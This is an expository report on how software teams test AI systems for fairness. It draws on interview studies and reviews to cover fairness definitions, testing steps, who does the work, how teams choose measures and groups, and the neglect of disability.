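# How software practitioners test AI systems for fairness: roles, methods and obstacles reported in interview studies

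## What fairness testing is and where the evidence comes from

Fairness testing is a branch of software testing that checks whether a system treats groups of people, or people who are alike in the relevant respects, differently without good reason. It mostly concerns machine-learning systems, which derive their decision rules from past data. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such systems in decisions about loans, jobs, treatment and bail. Psychometricians began to study the fairness of educational tests in the late 1960s, but most research on testing software for fairness is recent. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 papers on testing machine-learning software for fairness and found that 89% had appeared since 2019.

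Most research on fairness testing comes from universities and proposes methods. The main evidence on how software teams test for fairness in practice is what practitioners have said in interviews.

### A loan model and its possible faults

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) explains the subject with the example of a bank that uses software to decide on loan applications. The program reads each applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and the amount requested, then either approves or refuses the loan.

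Sensitive attributes are personal characteristics, such as age, race, gender, religion and disability, on which treatment should not wrongly depend. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) contrast them with legitimate attributes such as credit score and annual income, which bear directly on lending. The two kinds are not fully separate, because legitimate attributes carry information about sensitive ones. If older applicants have higher incomes and larger savings on average, a lending program that does not use age will still approve them more often.

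In 2016, the software Amazon used to choose which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods. It did not consider race explicitly, but it used postal codes, which correlated strongly with race. For the same reason, deleting the sensitive column from the data is a weak remedy. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, a model trained without that column was about as unfair as before.

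Such faults are commonly called bias, a word that covers several different things. Past loan officers may have refused women who would have repaid, so the model learns from wrong decisions (label bias). A postal code may stand in for race (feature bias). Someone may have assembled the records in a way that ties a group to refusals more closely than reality does (selection bias). A system can also behave unfairly just because the data contain few people from some group. These causes overlap and are hard to tell apart. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the user guide to Fairlearn, a software package that computes fairness measures, therefore avoids the word "bias" when describing what the package does and defines unfairness by the harm people suffer, whatever its cause.

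Software engineers use the narrower term "fairness bug", which Chen and colleagues define as any imperfection in a system that makes its actual behaviour depart from the fairness condition required of it. There is therefore no bug until somebody has stated a condition. The program that favours high savings has a fairness bug if the bank requires equal approval rates for younger and older applicants, but not if the bank requires only that age itself never change the answer. Fairness testing is any activity that reveals such bugs by running the software, which excludes inspecting the code by eye or proving its properties mathematically.

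### Group fairness and individual fairness

Most of the fairness conditions that researchers use belong to one of two families. One is group fairness, which compares results between groups. If 30% of applicants under 40 get a loan and 40% of applicants over 40 do, the gap is ten percentage points, and someone has to decide whether that is too much. A bank might also make a narrower comparison, requiring equal approval rates only among creditworthy applicants rather than among all applicants. Researchers have turned these ideas into dozens of formulas, some of which a system can satisfy together only in special circumstances.

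Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the relevant respects get similar results. In the simplest check, a paired-input test, the tester submits the same application twice, changing only the applicant's race, and compares the results. Galhotra and colleagues measure this kind of discrimination as the share of possible inputs for which such a change alters the outcome.

Each family can miss unfairness that the other detects. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 loan application profiles twice, once with the applicant listed as white and once as Black. In 50 profiles only the white version is approved, and in another 50 only the Black version is. The two approval rates are identical, so a group comparison finds no difference, yet race changed the decision for 100 of the 1,000 profiles. Galhotra and colleagues give a second case that looks more like evasion: a program approves the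 30% of one group who have the most savings and a random 30% of the other. The approval rates match, but the program applies different rules to the two groups.

Conversely, the program that looks only at income and savings will pass every paired-input test on age, because changing the age field doesn't change its output, but older applicants as a group will still get better results. Running one kind of check therefore doesn't replace running the other.

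Testers have to judge what to hold constant in a pair. If a tester changes a 64-year-old applicant's age to 24 and nothing else, the 24-year-old keeps four decades of savings. Under a stricter version, counterfactual fairness, the tester also changes whatever the sensitive attribute affects, which requires a causal model. Most of the test-generation techniques that Chen and colleagues reviewed change only the sensitive attribute.

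Their survey found as many papers on individual fairness as on group fairness, 46 of each, with eight covering both. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), a later and broader review, found that 56 of 95 studies focus on groups. Group comparisons have a practical advantage because testers can often make them with existing records. For individual comparisons, someone usually has to invent one of the two applicants, because it is hard to find two real ones who differ only in race.

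Neither family establishes what is fair. Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) object in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* that both ignore the effects of systematic disadvantage, and that evaluators apply Western demographic categories and notions of equity as if they were universal. This is a position paper with no new data, but part of its argument follows from the definition of a fairness bug alone. A system that passes a test meets the condition somebody chose, but that condition may be a poor standard of fairness.

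### Three kinds of harm

An AI system causes an allocation harm when it withholds an opportunity, a resource or information, for example by wrongly refusing someone a loan. It may also do this in hiring or school admissions.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people, even if it withholds nothing from them. Suppose the bank's app confirms identity by comparing a selfie with a passport photograph, and it fails more often for customers with dark skin. Those customers get worse service regardless of the loan model's decisions.

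Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) cites a search engine that showed advertisements for arrest records for names given mostly to African American babies but not for other names. Leaving a group out is also a representational harm, which Fairlearn's developers call erasure. Their example is a text generator that returns nothing when a user asks about female scientists of the 1800s. A chatbot that explains a loan refusal to the customer has far more room to demean people than a loan model that answers only yes or no.

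Some kinds of harm are easier to count than others. A tester can easily tally approvals, refusals and failed identity checks by group. To count demeaning sentences, someone must first judge which ones are demeaning, and people may disagree. Fairlearn's developers state that their package is best suited to allocation and quality-of-service harms because these are the easiest to measure. One system can do several kinds of harm at once, sometimes to the same people.

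### The eight steps of the research procedure

Chen and colleagues combined the methods in the literature into a single workflow. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) presents this workflow as eight steps. The steps for the loan model are as follows.

1. State the fairness condition. The bank's engineers write down what fair treatment means for this system, for example that approval rates for women and men may differ by no more than a fixed margin. Vague wording defeats the purpose. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background", which leaves developers unsure what to measure.

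2. Find or create a test oracle, the rule that says whether an observed result passes or fails. In ordinary testing the rule can usually be applied to one output at a time. A single refused loan reveals nothing about fairness, so here the rule has to look at a pair of applications or at whole groups. For pairs it is simple: the two answers must match, and nobody needs to know which answer was correct. For groups, someone must set the threshold beyond which a gap counts as a failure.

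3. Obtain test inputs, either by sampling real applications or by generating artificial ones. Generated inputs can be absurd. One of the survey's examples is a loan to a ten-year-old.

4. Run the inputs through the system and look for violations of the condition.

5. Judge whether the tests were adequate, that is, whether they would have found the fairness bugs that exist.

6. Write a bug report from which colleagues can reproduce the fault and locate it.

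7. Repair the software. The fault may lie in the training data, in the program that trains the model or in the model itself. Engineers then test again, and repeat the cycle until the system meets the condition.

8. Monitor the system after release, using the applications that real customers send in.

This report compares the practice that interviewees describe with these steps, which research has covered unevenly. The papers that Chen and colleagues collected, up to the spring of 2023, deal mainly with generating inputs and finding oracles. Chen and colleagues knew of no research on adequacy. Testers of ordinary software can count how many lines of code their tests have exercised, but no one had shown that such a count is related to undiscovered unfairness. A team that skips the fifth step is therefore skipping one for which the literature offered no method.

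Fairness tests also cover only some parts of the system. In principle engineers can test every part: the training data, the training program, the underlying software library, the finished model, and ordinary components such as the application form. The survey found fairness tests for data, training programs and models, but none for libraries or ordinary components, although a badly designed form could put some applicants at a disadvantage before the model processes their applications.

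Nepomuceno and Petrillo, whose search ran to September 2025, found a similar concentration across software fairness research as a whole. Of their 95 studies, 46 address implementation and 38 address testing, while only seven address planning, seven deployment and nine maintenance. They also judged the work largely academic, with little industry collaboration and solutions still some way from industrial use. Such research can show that a method finds fairness bugs in a well-known dataset, but one has to ask a software company's staff whether anyone there has the time, data or authority to use it.

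### The three interview studies

Three studies did that at some length. All relied on semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but may follow up freely.

| Study | Who took part | Where | When | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Souza Santos and colleagues | 22 interviewees: 9 data scientists, 4 testers, 4 designers, 3 programmers, 1 researcher, 1 manager | Four projects in one South American software company | Interviews from 1 June to 5 July 2024 | How professionals test AI systems for fairness and bias |
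| Boufaied and colleagues | 26 interviewees, mainly AI researchers, engineers and data scientists | Projects in 23 countries | Published 2025 | How teams define, document, implement and check fairness requirements |
| Holstein and colleagues | 35 interviewees, then a survey of 267 practitioners | Interviews in 25 product teams at 10 companies | Published May 2019 | What teams need in order to build fairer products |

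The company that de Souza Santos and colleagues studied has about 1,200 employees and clients on four continents. One of the four projects translates sign language into Portuguese text, and another recognises faces. A third builds predictive models and digital twins (software replicas of physical equipment) for the petroleum and energy sector. The fourth uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in education. In interviews of 15 to 25 minutes, the researchers asked participants how they identify bias in their system, what they do when they find it, who is responsible for testing, and what steps the testing follows. They also collected test plans and internal documents from participants.

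Boufaied and colleagues interviewed people with six months to 18 years of experience, for 45 minutes on average. Their 15 open-ended questions start earlier in the development cycle and cover what participants understand by fairness, how a concern becomes a written requirement, which problems surface early in a project, and how teams weigh fairness against deadlines, functionality and model performance. When a participant did not know the term "fairness", the interviewers explained it as the absence of discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or gender.

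The study by Holstein and colleagues is older and mainly of historical interest here, since it predates the spread of products built on large language models. They described it as the first systematic investigation of what commercial machine-learning teams need to address fairness. They interviewed six product managers and then 29 other practitioners, whose products included web search, speech and translation software, tutoring systems, recommender systems and the chatbots of that time. In the main round, interviewers took each person through the stages of their team's work, from collecting data to dealing with problems once they were found, and asked for specific episodes. They also asked what people would want to ask an all-knowing adviser if they could return to such an episode. The survey of 267 practitioners covered the same stages to find out how common the interviewees' difficulties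 were.

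## Who does the testing

Testers usually check a software company's products, so de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed them first. They learned that other people on the four projects were also checking for bias. Data scientists evaluated datasets and models, programmers ran unit tests (small automated checks of single pieces of code), and designers examined screens and interactions. The researchers therefore widened their sample, and only four of their 22 interviewees were testers. Because that proportion reflects whom they could recruit, it does not measure how much of the work testers do.

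The interviews show a division of labour. Data scientists lead the main work of running test cases, studying the results, adjusting the model or its data, and running the cases again. They and the programmers also calculate the performance measures. Testers mostly help by proposing scenarios, and their experience often guides the team when it changes test inputs or invents new ones. For the loan model, a tester might suggest trying an applicant who has recently changed her surname, and a designer might notice that the form rejects people without a fixed address. A data scientist would then run the tester's case and compare the outcomes.

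### Data scientists and testers

Data scientists are an obvious choice to test for fairness because they have the training data and the model and can correct many faults themselves. But they are checking their own work, and they tend to check the part they built. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023), a software engineer complained that technical colleagues looked mainly at their models' output and gave no thought to how the models interact with real customers. A team probably has this problem if its only fairness evidence is model scores and nobody can describe a customer whom a fault would hurt.

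Testers are more detached from the model than the people who build it, and their job is to imagine how a product might fail. Yet they play a small part in fairness testing. De Souza Santos and colleagues attribute this to the available methods, which deal mainly with designing datasets and evaluating models, work that belongs to data scientists. The explanation fits the research literature, in which Chen and colleagues found no fairness tests for ordinary components such as application forms.

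The lack of suitable methods is the researchers' interpretation, and their own interviews suggest another cause. Testers often had little or no training in fairness, and one participant said that testing AI at all was new to many people on the team. Testers need techniques for checking interfaces and whole systems if methods are the obstacle, or training if it is knowledge. In either case, data scientists make important decisions about fairness tests without the testers' expertise. A tester might, for instance, be able to describe a worrying case but have no test oracle to judge it by.

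### Who interprets the fairness requirement

Before testing a system for fairness, someone has to work out what a fairness requirement means for that system. Boufaied and colleagues asked their 26 interviewees who does this. Nine named technical staff or experts in the field where the system would operate, seven described cross-functional teams, and four named managers. The researchers conclude that practitioners largely make these decisions themselves, with little direction from above. Asked separately how teams handle the requirements during development, only two interviewees described oversight by supervisors or other stakeholders.

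These counts are rough because some interviewees gave no usable answer and one person's answer could count under more than one heading. Most interviewees had technical jobs and may have been more likely to name the colleagues they work with every day. Most also worked in teams of four to 12 people, which leaves little room for a separate fairness role.

Technical staff are worth involving because they know what they can measure, but their roles can be very loosely assigned. One interviewee said that "whoever is a domain expert or knowledgeable about AI/ML is involved", so the meaning of the fairness requirement may depend on who is available. If two engineers on the same project interpret the requirement differently, its meaning is still unsettled.

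Managers can settle such a disagreement. One interviewee listed a senior engineering manager, a director and a vice-president as the people who interpret fairness requirements. But people at that level may never see the test results, and may approve a requirement that the engineers cannot turn into a test. An approved requirement with no measure or threshold would be a sign that this had happened.

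Other interviewees described a longer chain. In one company the project manager and team lead came first, followed by developers, designers and testers, while a business analyst made sure that the team addressed the requirements. Another interviewee's list included the client, the government, and the teams that label and test the data. A wide group can catch misunderstandings that one profession would miss, but it can also leave nobody accountable for the result. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) reports that professionals often do not know how much decision-making power the various roles have. A company could check for this problem by asking several team members who has the authority to delay a release after a failed fairness test.

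### Bridging work between professions

When several professions share the testing, someone has to get them to check the same thing. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues studied this coordination with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. They held 17 interviews of about an hour each, then five workshops with 12 people, six of whom they had already interviewed. The largest groups were data scientists and user experience (UX) practitioners, who study or design how people use a product. Product managers, engineers, research scientists and subject-matter experts also took part. All 23 had worked on fairness with colleagues from other professions.

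The researchers use "bridging" to mean colleagues' efforts to overcome differences in how they understand and evaluate fairness. Data scientists and machine-learning engineers tended to judge a system by its model's outputs. Designers and product managers knew more about customers' concerns but often could not turn them into measurements. One product manager turned some regular team meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where everyone reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives and discussed what they meant for the product. In the loan example, a false positive is an approved applicant who fails to repay, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. For each step in building the model, the product team supplied a fairness requirement and the engineers supplied instructions for implementing it.

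A UX practitioner who ran similar sessions sketched frameworks while colleagues talked, to show how the evaluations they mentioned were connected. The colleagues then began to use similar terms. Elsewhere, a data scientist and several UX researchers compiled a glossary that explained fairness measures using real situations from their company's healthcare services. A product manager added examples to the company's general fairness guidelines to show what each meant for software that detects sentiment in text. Some participants ran design workshops, in one case using a deck of cards with a hundred questions about values and ethics. Others organised hackathons, short programming events that engineers already knew and liked.

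Through these efforts, one subject-matter expert realised that some co-workers did not know AI systems could cause representational harms. A team like that may test its approval rates carefully but never check how its chatbot's output portrays people. The participants thought that bridging helped, but the study did not measure whether their teams found more fairness bugs afterwards.

Some participants attached fairness work to something their company already required, a tactic the researchers call "piggybacking". A data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias, and the company rejected it several times. A teammate then suggested adding fairness questions to the privacy impact assessment, a questionnaire required of every product team before a launch. Every team then saw the questions, and people from other teams began to ask how they could work on fairness.

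The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted a separate fairness assessment eventually. The arrangement also depends on already having a strong privacy procedure. All the participants who used this tactic worked for companies with at least 25,000 employees.

Participants also adopted the engineers' preference for numbers. One product manager introduced a scale from 1 to 10 because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". A model feature with no analysis of fairness or explainability scored low on this scale. Other product managers used numbers in the same way but doubted that they were the best way to represent fairness. One said the numbers lost much of the nuance. A team that can raise its score but can't name any change for users is probably improving the score rather than fairness.

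### Who bears the cost

Bridging takes a lot of time, and the people who benefit don't see much of the work. At a small consultancy, colleagues kept asking a machine-learning engineer the same questions about fairness, so she wrote a free "crash course" in her spare time. The company made it standard material for new employees. To keep up with research, she sometimes had to make major revisions several times in one week. She and other workshop participants said that team leaders usually overlooked such efforts.

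Colleagues could also be impatient. When one UX practitioner scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already held one and found the answer. A research scientist described engineers and data scientists walking out of meetings and leaving others to turn the discussion into working practices. The engineer who wrote the crash course was frustrated that others avoided responsibility, but as a woman of colour she often felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone on why fairness should come first.

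Deng, Yildirim and colleagues conclude that the work often falls to a few self-motivated people. Nobody assigned or paid them to do it, and most of their employers did not count it in annual evaluations.

Volunteers care about fairness and can start before the company has created a budget or a post, and in some companies no fairness work would happen without them. But the work may stop when they tire of it or leave. Managers have reason to worry if one person has written all the fairness documents, or if the meetings lapse whenever that person is away.

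The sample probably overrepresents volunteers, because everyone in it had already worked on fairness. It may include few of the colleagues who left that work to others. Those colleagues might have given other reasons for not taking part, such as a competing deadline or a discussion that never produced anything they could build.

### Specialist responsible AI staff

A company can relieve its volunteers by creating jobs for fairness work. Many companies group fairness with transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns under the label "responsible AI". Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found a move toward such jobs. In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually depended on individual advocates or on model developers reacting to a public incident. Some developers discovered bias by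 chance, and some informal assessments began in casual conversations at work.

Studies published since 2023 more often describe people in dedicated roles, including responsible AI engineers, data scientists, designers and user researchers, as well as ethics specialists and policy analysts. In one 2025 study, many of the fairness specialists had already built their own testing pipelines, which are fixed sequences of checks that can be rerun. The reviewers consider the shift to dedicated roles real but incomplete. Recruitment may explain part of it, since researchers who look for people with "responsible AI" in their job title will find people in such roles.

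Specialists can build expertise that a product team would have to acquire from scratch, and they can apply lessons from one product to the next. But there are few of them, and according to Deng, Balayn and colleagues, many studies describe severely understaffed teams whose members take on work beyond their formal roles, which contributes to burnout. The product team often sets the specialists' timetable and budget, so they may have time only for a superficial check. Some practitioners feared that their reviews were becoming box-ticking. This may be happening if every product passes and no review has ever led to a change.

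Start-ups find it harder to support this work because many are struggling to survive and have no dedicated team. Even in the regulated fields of finance, human resources and healthcare, the review's studies found that organisations often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

### User researchers, product managers and legal staff

The 2026 review also found that companies increasingly involve UX researchers in fairness testing. These researchers can report how people experience a product, which a table of approval rates does not show. For example, a customer may feel humiliated by the wording of a refusal even if the refusal was correct.

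Users often have limited influence because they are brought in late. Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that companies usually consult users through intermediaries such as UX researchers, and only after settling a product's main features. User feedback can then reveal faults but has little effect on the basic design. Companies also set up most of their feedback channels for other purposes, so complaints about fairness may reach the testers only indirectly. If UX researchers keep hearing a complaint that no test case covers, they and the testers are not working together.

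Product managers are well placed to coordinate fairness testing because they deal with both customers and engineers. But they are also responsible for releasing the product, which gives them a reason to postpone checks that might delay it. In several workshops that the review covers, product managers and UX researchers were frustrated when they tried to write requirements or plans for fairness testing. They often underestimated the resources they would need and the technical limits they would face.

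Legal and compliance staff know what the law requires, and their demands are harder for a product team to ignore. One of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees worked in an organisation where a regulatory officer recorded the fairness requirements in an ethics document that went through formal approval. Many other interviewees said they lacked such a written record. But many compliance professionals and product managers in the reviewed studies felt unprepared to turn high-level policy into something developers could implement, and engineers often lacked training in explaining the results of a fairness audit to non-technical colleagues. An organisation can therefore complete the paperwork without changing its tests.

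### The claim that diverse teams find more bias

Many practitioners believe that diversity among a team's members matters as much as its mix of professions. One of de Souza Santos and colleagues' interviewees said that the team's lack of diversity had made some types of bias harder to identify. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) gives the fullest account of this view, based on responses from 25 practitioners. The participants credited diverse teams with noticing bias earlier, understanding users better, recognising systemic discrimination, making fairer decisions, solving complicated problems and keeping unexamined assumptions out of the system.

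A deaf team member led colleagues, who had treated accessibility as a side issue, to rethink the basic assumptions behind an interaction's design. One participant said that including someone from the deaf community had "completely changed the way we worked". Another team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes patches of skin to lose their colour, and other visible skin conditions. A participant on that team said that computer vision systems often perform poorly on dark-skinned people, and that a team without racial and cultural diversity may be slow to notice and fix the problem.

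The study's 25 interviews covered the same company and the same four projects as the fairness-testing study, and took place in the same five weeks of 2024. The two papers probably share many participants, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In the diversity study, the interviewers asked how diversity affects the detection and reduction of bias. No participant reported conflict or other drawbacks, although earlier research on software teams had found both benefits and tensions. The researchers acknowledge that this framing may have encouraged favourable answers, and that participants, who were not anonymous to the interviewers, may have said what seemed socially desirable. The researchers did not compare diverse teams with uniform ones or count the fairness bugs that each found.

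The example of the deaf colleague is convincing, but it may show only that a sign-language product needs people who know sign language and the lives of its users. A team could get some of that knowledge by consulting deaf users, though one participant thought that understanding the problem without deaf people in the process would have taken a lot of effort and money. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), a case study that also draws on practitioners' accounts, lists "Homogeneous Team Composition" as an indicator of bias. The term covers similar professional backgrounds and life experiences as well as similar demographics.

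Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, put part of the claim to an experimental test. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them attending a university bootcamp, to write programs that predicted people's mathematics scores from biographical details. The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

- training data with a realistic selection problem, so that the people in it did not properly represent the population
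- training data without that problem
- the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the flawed data, the reminder and a short, plainly written paper on correcting the problem

The engineers' programs then made predictions for 20,000 new people, whose actual scores the researchers knew. The researchers also ran paired-input tests on gender.

The study found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, minority engineers, or engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers. Flawed training data caused most of the bias. The plain reminder made predictions more accurate overall, but mainly by making them less erratic, not less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice, which is discouraging for companies that hope to solve the problem by circulating a guide.

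One result does favour mixed teams. The engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender, so two men were likely to make similar mistakes. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman combined information that was just as useful but less repetitive, and this improved the quality of the predictions, though not necessarily their fairness.

Cowgill and colleagues studied engineers who each wrote a program for a task someone else had defined, whereas the interviewees talked mostly about teams that discuss what to build and whom to test it on. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that a programmer's gender or minority status alone makes the code fairer, but it provides little evidence on whether a mixed team thinks of more cases to test. The evidence is also weak for Black and Latino engineers, who together made up only about 5% of the sample.

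Diverse teams plausibly notice more fairness problems, but so far the evidence is mainly the testimony of people who work in them. A company that acts on this belief may hire one person from an under-represented group and expect them to speak for everyone in it, which adds to the unpaid work that volunteers already do. This has probably happened if every question about bias goes to the same colleague, whatever their job is.

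## Deciding what counts as unfair and which groups to compare

A team testing a system for fairness has to decide what counts as a failure. Practitioners often disagree about this because they mean different things by fairness.

### How practitioners define fairness

Boufaied and colleagues asked their 26 interviewees what fairness meant to them in software or AI development. Twelve focused on data, describing a system as fair if it learns from balanced, accurate and representative records. Ten focused on the model's behaviour, saying, for example, that sensitive attributes should not influence its decisions. Four described fairness as an ethical duty, and one of them said, "I don't have a quantification for it." Some answers fit more than one of these categories.

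These definitions lead to different tests. An engineer who thinks of fairness as good data will inspect the bank's loan records and may notice that they include few older applicants. One who thinks of it as model behaviour will compare the decisions that older and younger applicants receive. Someone who sees it as an ethical duty may insist on honest reporting, but a test still requires a measure of fairness.

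One AI researcher, asked for an example of a fairness concern, described a COVID-19 dataset and said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. This definition would make fairness testing unnecessary, but overall accuracy cannot establish that a model is fair. Suppose a loan model is correct for 765 of 900 applicants from one group but only 40 of 100 from another. Its overall accuracy is 80.5%, yet it is wrong for 60% of the smaller group.

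The interviewers then explained what they meant by fairness, and his later answers improved. They also guided another participant, who had said at the start that he had never heard of fairness before. The counts therefore include some prompted answers and probably overstate how much practitioners knew.

In *Navigating Fairness*, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 AI practitioners, 13 of them in Australia, without giving them a definition of fairness. They accepted only people who had dealt with a fairness problem at work. Ten interviewees described a fair system as one without bias, and 13 listed qualities it should have; one person did both. Four of those who listed qualities mentioned transparency or explainability, which companies and governments usually treat as separate from fairness, and five mentioned accuracy. Eight interviewees said they looked for inaccuracy as a way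 of ensuring fairness.

Boufaied and colleagues left fairness out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting only people interested in it. Practitioners in both studies nevertheless confused fairness with accuracy, so some experience of fairness problems does not seem to prevent the mistake. Ten of Pant and colleagues' interviewees said they had trouble understanding bias or fairness.

Accuracy figures can reveal a quality-of-service harm only if a team calculates them separately for each group. A team that offers a single accuracy figure as its fairness result has probably not tested for fairness.

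### What teams test

De Souza Santos and colleagues found three targets in their 22 interviews:

- Diversity and inclusivity: whether the software works fairly for different kinds of people. One team introduced people with different skin tones and watched how the algorithm responded to each of them.
- Model consistency: whether the model gives stable results when its inputs are unfamiliar. One team checked whether its model performed well on data it had never seen.
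- Data representation and balancing: whether the training data cover groups evenly. One team checked whether the classes in its data were well distributed.

The researchers count all three as fairness testing, although they call the last two more technical. Only the test with different skin tones clearly qualifies, because it compares how the system treats different people. Testing a model on unseen data is a routine check of general quality, but it becomes a fairness test if the team reports the results by group.

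Checking the data can reveal a possible cause of unfairness, but a team still has to examine the model's decisions. Data checks can also miss the relevant imbalance. In machine learning a "class" is often an outcome, such as approval or refusal, and a dataset with equal numbers of approvals and refusals may contain hardly any older applicants. Even under diversity and inclusivity, two of the four published quotations are about building a more varied dataset. Teams may therefore compare groups less often than the list of targets suggests.

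Four participants admitted that they had not thoroughly tested how their models would respond to extreme changes in data. One gave the example of large variations in lighting, and another mentioned concept drift, in which the patterns a model has learned no longer hold. This is mainly a gap in general quality testing, but the resulting failures may affect some groups more than others. For instance, poor light could make a face-recognition system fail more often for people with dark skin, and a team that had tested only in good light would not know.

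### How teams choose measures

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, observed teams making these choices. They recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies and first interviewed a product manager on each team. Seven teams then took part in two 90-minute workshops, two to six weeks apart. Each team planned a disaggregated evaluation of its own product, which reports the system's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. The products included chatbots, text prediction, meeting summaries and fraud detection.

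A researcher led each team through five decisions:

1. what good performance means for the product, and how to measure it
2. which uses and places to consider
3. which people are most likely to get poor results
4. what data the evaluation needs
5. how to judge from the results whether the system is fair

The researchers encouraged the teams to continue between the workshops, but none discussed these topics in the meantime.

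Choosing a measure was easy for teams whose field already had one. Developers of speech-to-text software, for example, can compare the share of words the system gets wrong for each group. Most teams had no such standard. The developers of one text-prediction system usually counted how often people accepted its suggestions, but their product manager said that "usage is not a success metric". A difference in usage between two groups might point to a problem without showing what the problem was. The team invented new measures of output quality and of how catastrophic the failures were. A new measure can more closely reflect the harm that concerns a team, but several teams that created one could not agree whether to use it or keep the familiar one.

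Some disagreements about measures were disagreements about whom the system should serve. The fraud-detection team had to consider the companies that ran money-transfer platforms, the government auditors who checked those platforms, and the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag. One team member said it "came close to becoming a literal fight" between the team's fraud specialists, who wanted the model to be as strict as possible, and the business side, which did not want to label almost every client a fraudster.

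The team made the two sides meet, and eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view". That discussion was about overall performance, so when the team turned to fairness, it could not choose a measure without consulting them again. Nobody had consulted the people whose payments were at stake. The technical manager said that the customer defined the best measure, and by "customer" he meant the platforms.

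### Whom teams consult and which groups they put first

Participants wanted advice from experts and members of the groups concerned. One product manager thought that native speakers of a dialect should agree to decisions about it. But most teams talked only to customers and users, and many did so only to get feedback on a product. Otherwise they relied on their own experience, which is quick and free but works badly for people unlike the team. If every group on a team's list is represented on the team, the team may have missed others.

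Every team identified more groups than one evaluation could cover, and participants discussed how to choose among them more than any other part of the workshops. They suggested four reasons for prioritizing a group.

The ground most directly connected with fairness was the severity of the harm, but teams had to guess at it because they had no regular way of asking the people affected. Some wanted to multiply the severity by the number of people likely to be harmed. This treats each person's harm equally, but it can rank a minor problem for a large group above a serious problem for a small one.

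Three of the seven teams considered how easily they could fix a problem, and some also favoured groups for which they already had data. Choosing this way gets work started, but a team may report steady progress while continuing to put off the hardest cases. One team, for example, could quickly improve its text prediction for speakers of British English, who are unlikely to have had especially poor results or to suffer much disadvantage generally.

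Participants also considered bad publicity, imagining newspaper headlines or an offensive chatbot reply that spread on social media. Fear of embarrassment can persuade managers who would ignore other arguments, and embarrassing failures are sometimes also seriously harmful. One participant ranked speakers of African-American language high for both severity of harm and risk of bad publicity. But setting priorities by publicity favours people who can make their complaints widely known.

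Teams also used business value to decide which groups to compare. Almost every team's company launched products by market tier, often starting with English in the United States and Canada. If fairness tests follow the same order, speakers of less profitable languages wait longer for both the product and the tests. One product manager worried that people in those markets would fall further behind if a tool that made others more productive reached them two years later. The companies launched products where they saw a market, whether or not anyone had completed an evaluation.

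Some participants wanted their company to issue a single list of groups that every team must consider. This would save teams from duplicating work and make omissions visible. Madaio and colleagues doubt that such a list would reflect the needs of marginalised people, since the company would write it with the same commercial priorities. A global list could also miss groups that face disadvantage only in certain countries.

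All the teams volunteered, six of the seven in the workshops worked on language technology, and a researcher was present to raise the questions. The workshops are good evidence of how people reason when asked to choose groups to compare, but weaker evidence about teams that never hold such a meeting.

### Disability as an overlooked group

Disability is on most lists of sensitive attributes, but teams often leave it out of their tests. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 AI practitioners at the large technology company where the researchers worked. One safety analyst said reviewers tested for gender, race and religion "but we never focused on disability". Another analyst reviewed a project that detected people in images and video. The team had compared results by gender, skin tone and age, and seemed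 confused when the analyst asked about people with disabilities or physical differences.

The company's division of labour contributed to the problem. It had one set of guidelines for accessibility, written mainly for conventional screens and buttons, and another for responsible AI. A missing caption clearly belonged under accessibility, but it was less clear who should deal with an image generator that produced an angry old man in a wheelchair when given a request involving disability. Staff had no general procedure for deciding such cases, so each side could assume that the other would handle them.

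The two sets of rules could also conflict. One team wanted to let blind and low-vision users ask an AI system about images, but the responsible AI policy required a filter that blocked content such as pornography. The filter applied to everyone, but only people who depended on the system's descriptions lost access, and a safety analyst objected that sighted users could still see the same images.

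Testers who add "disabled people" to the list of groups often need to specify which disabilities they mean, because an average over all disabled users can hide a complete failure for some of them. *Cripping AI* (2026), a conference paper on disability and AI, rejects a rigid division between disabled and non-disabled people. One manager said that studies aimed for about 10% disabled participants, which means two people in a study of 20. Those two might be a blind person and a wheelchair user, whose experience would be of little help in testing how well a voice assistant works for people with speech disabilities. Naming the relevant disability is more useful but makes it harder to find participants. When an image generator drew people with limb differences badly, one team looked for colleagues with prosthetic limbs and could not find a suitable group.

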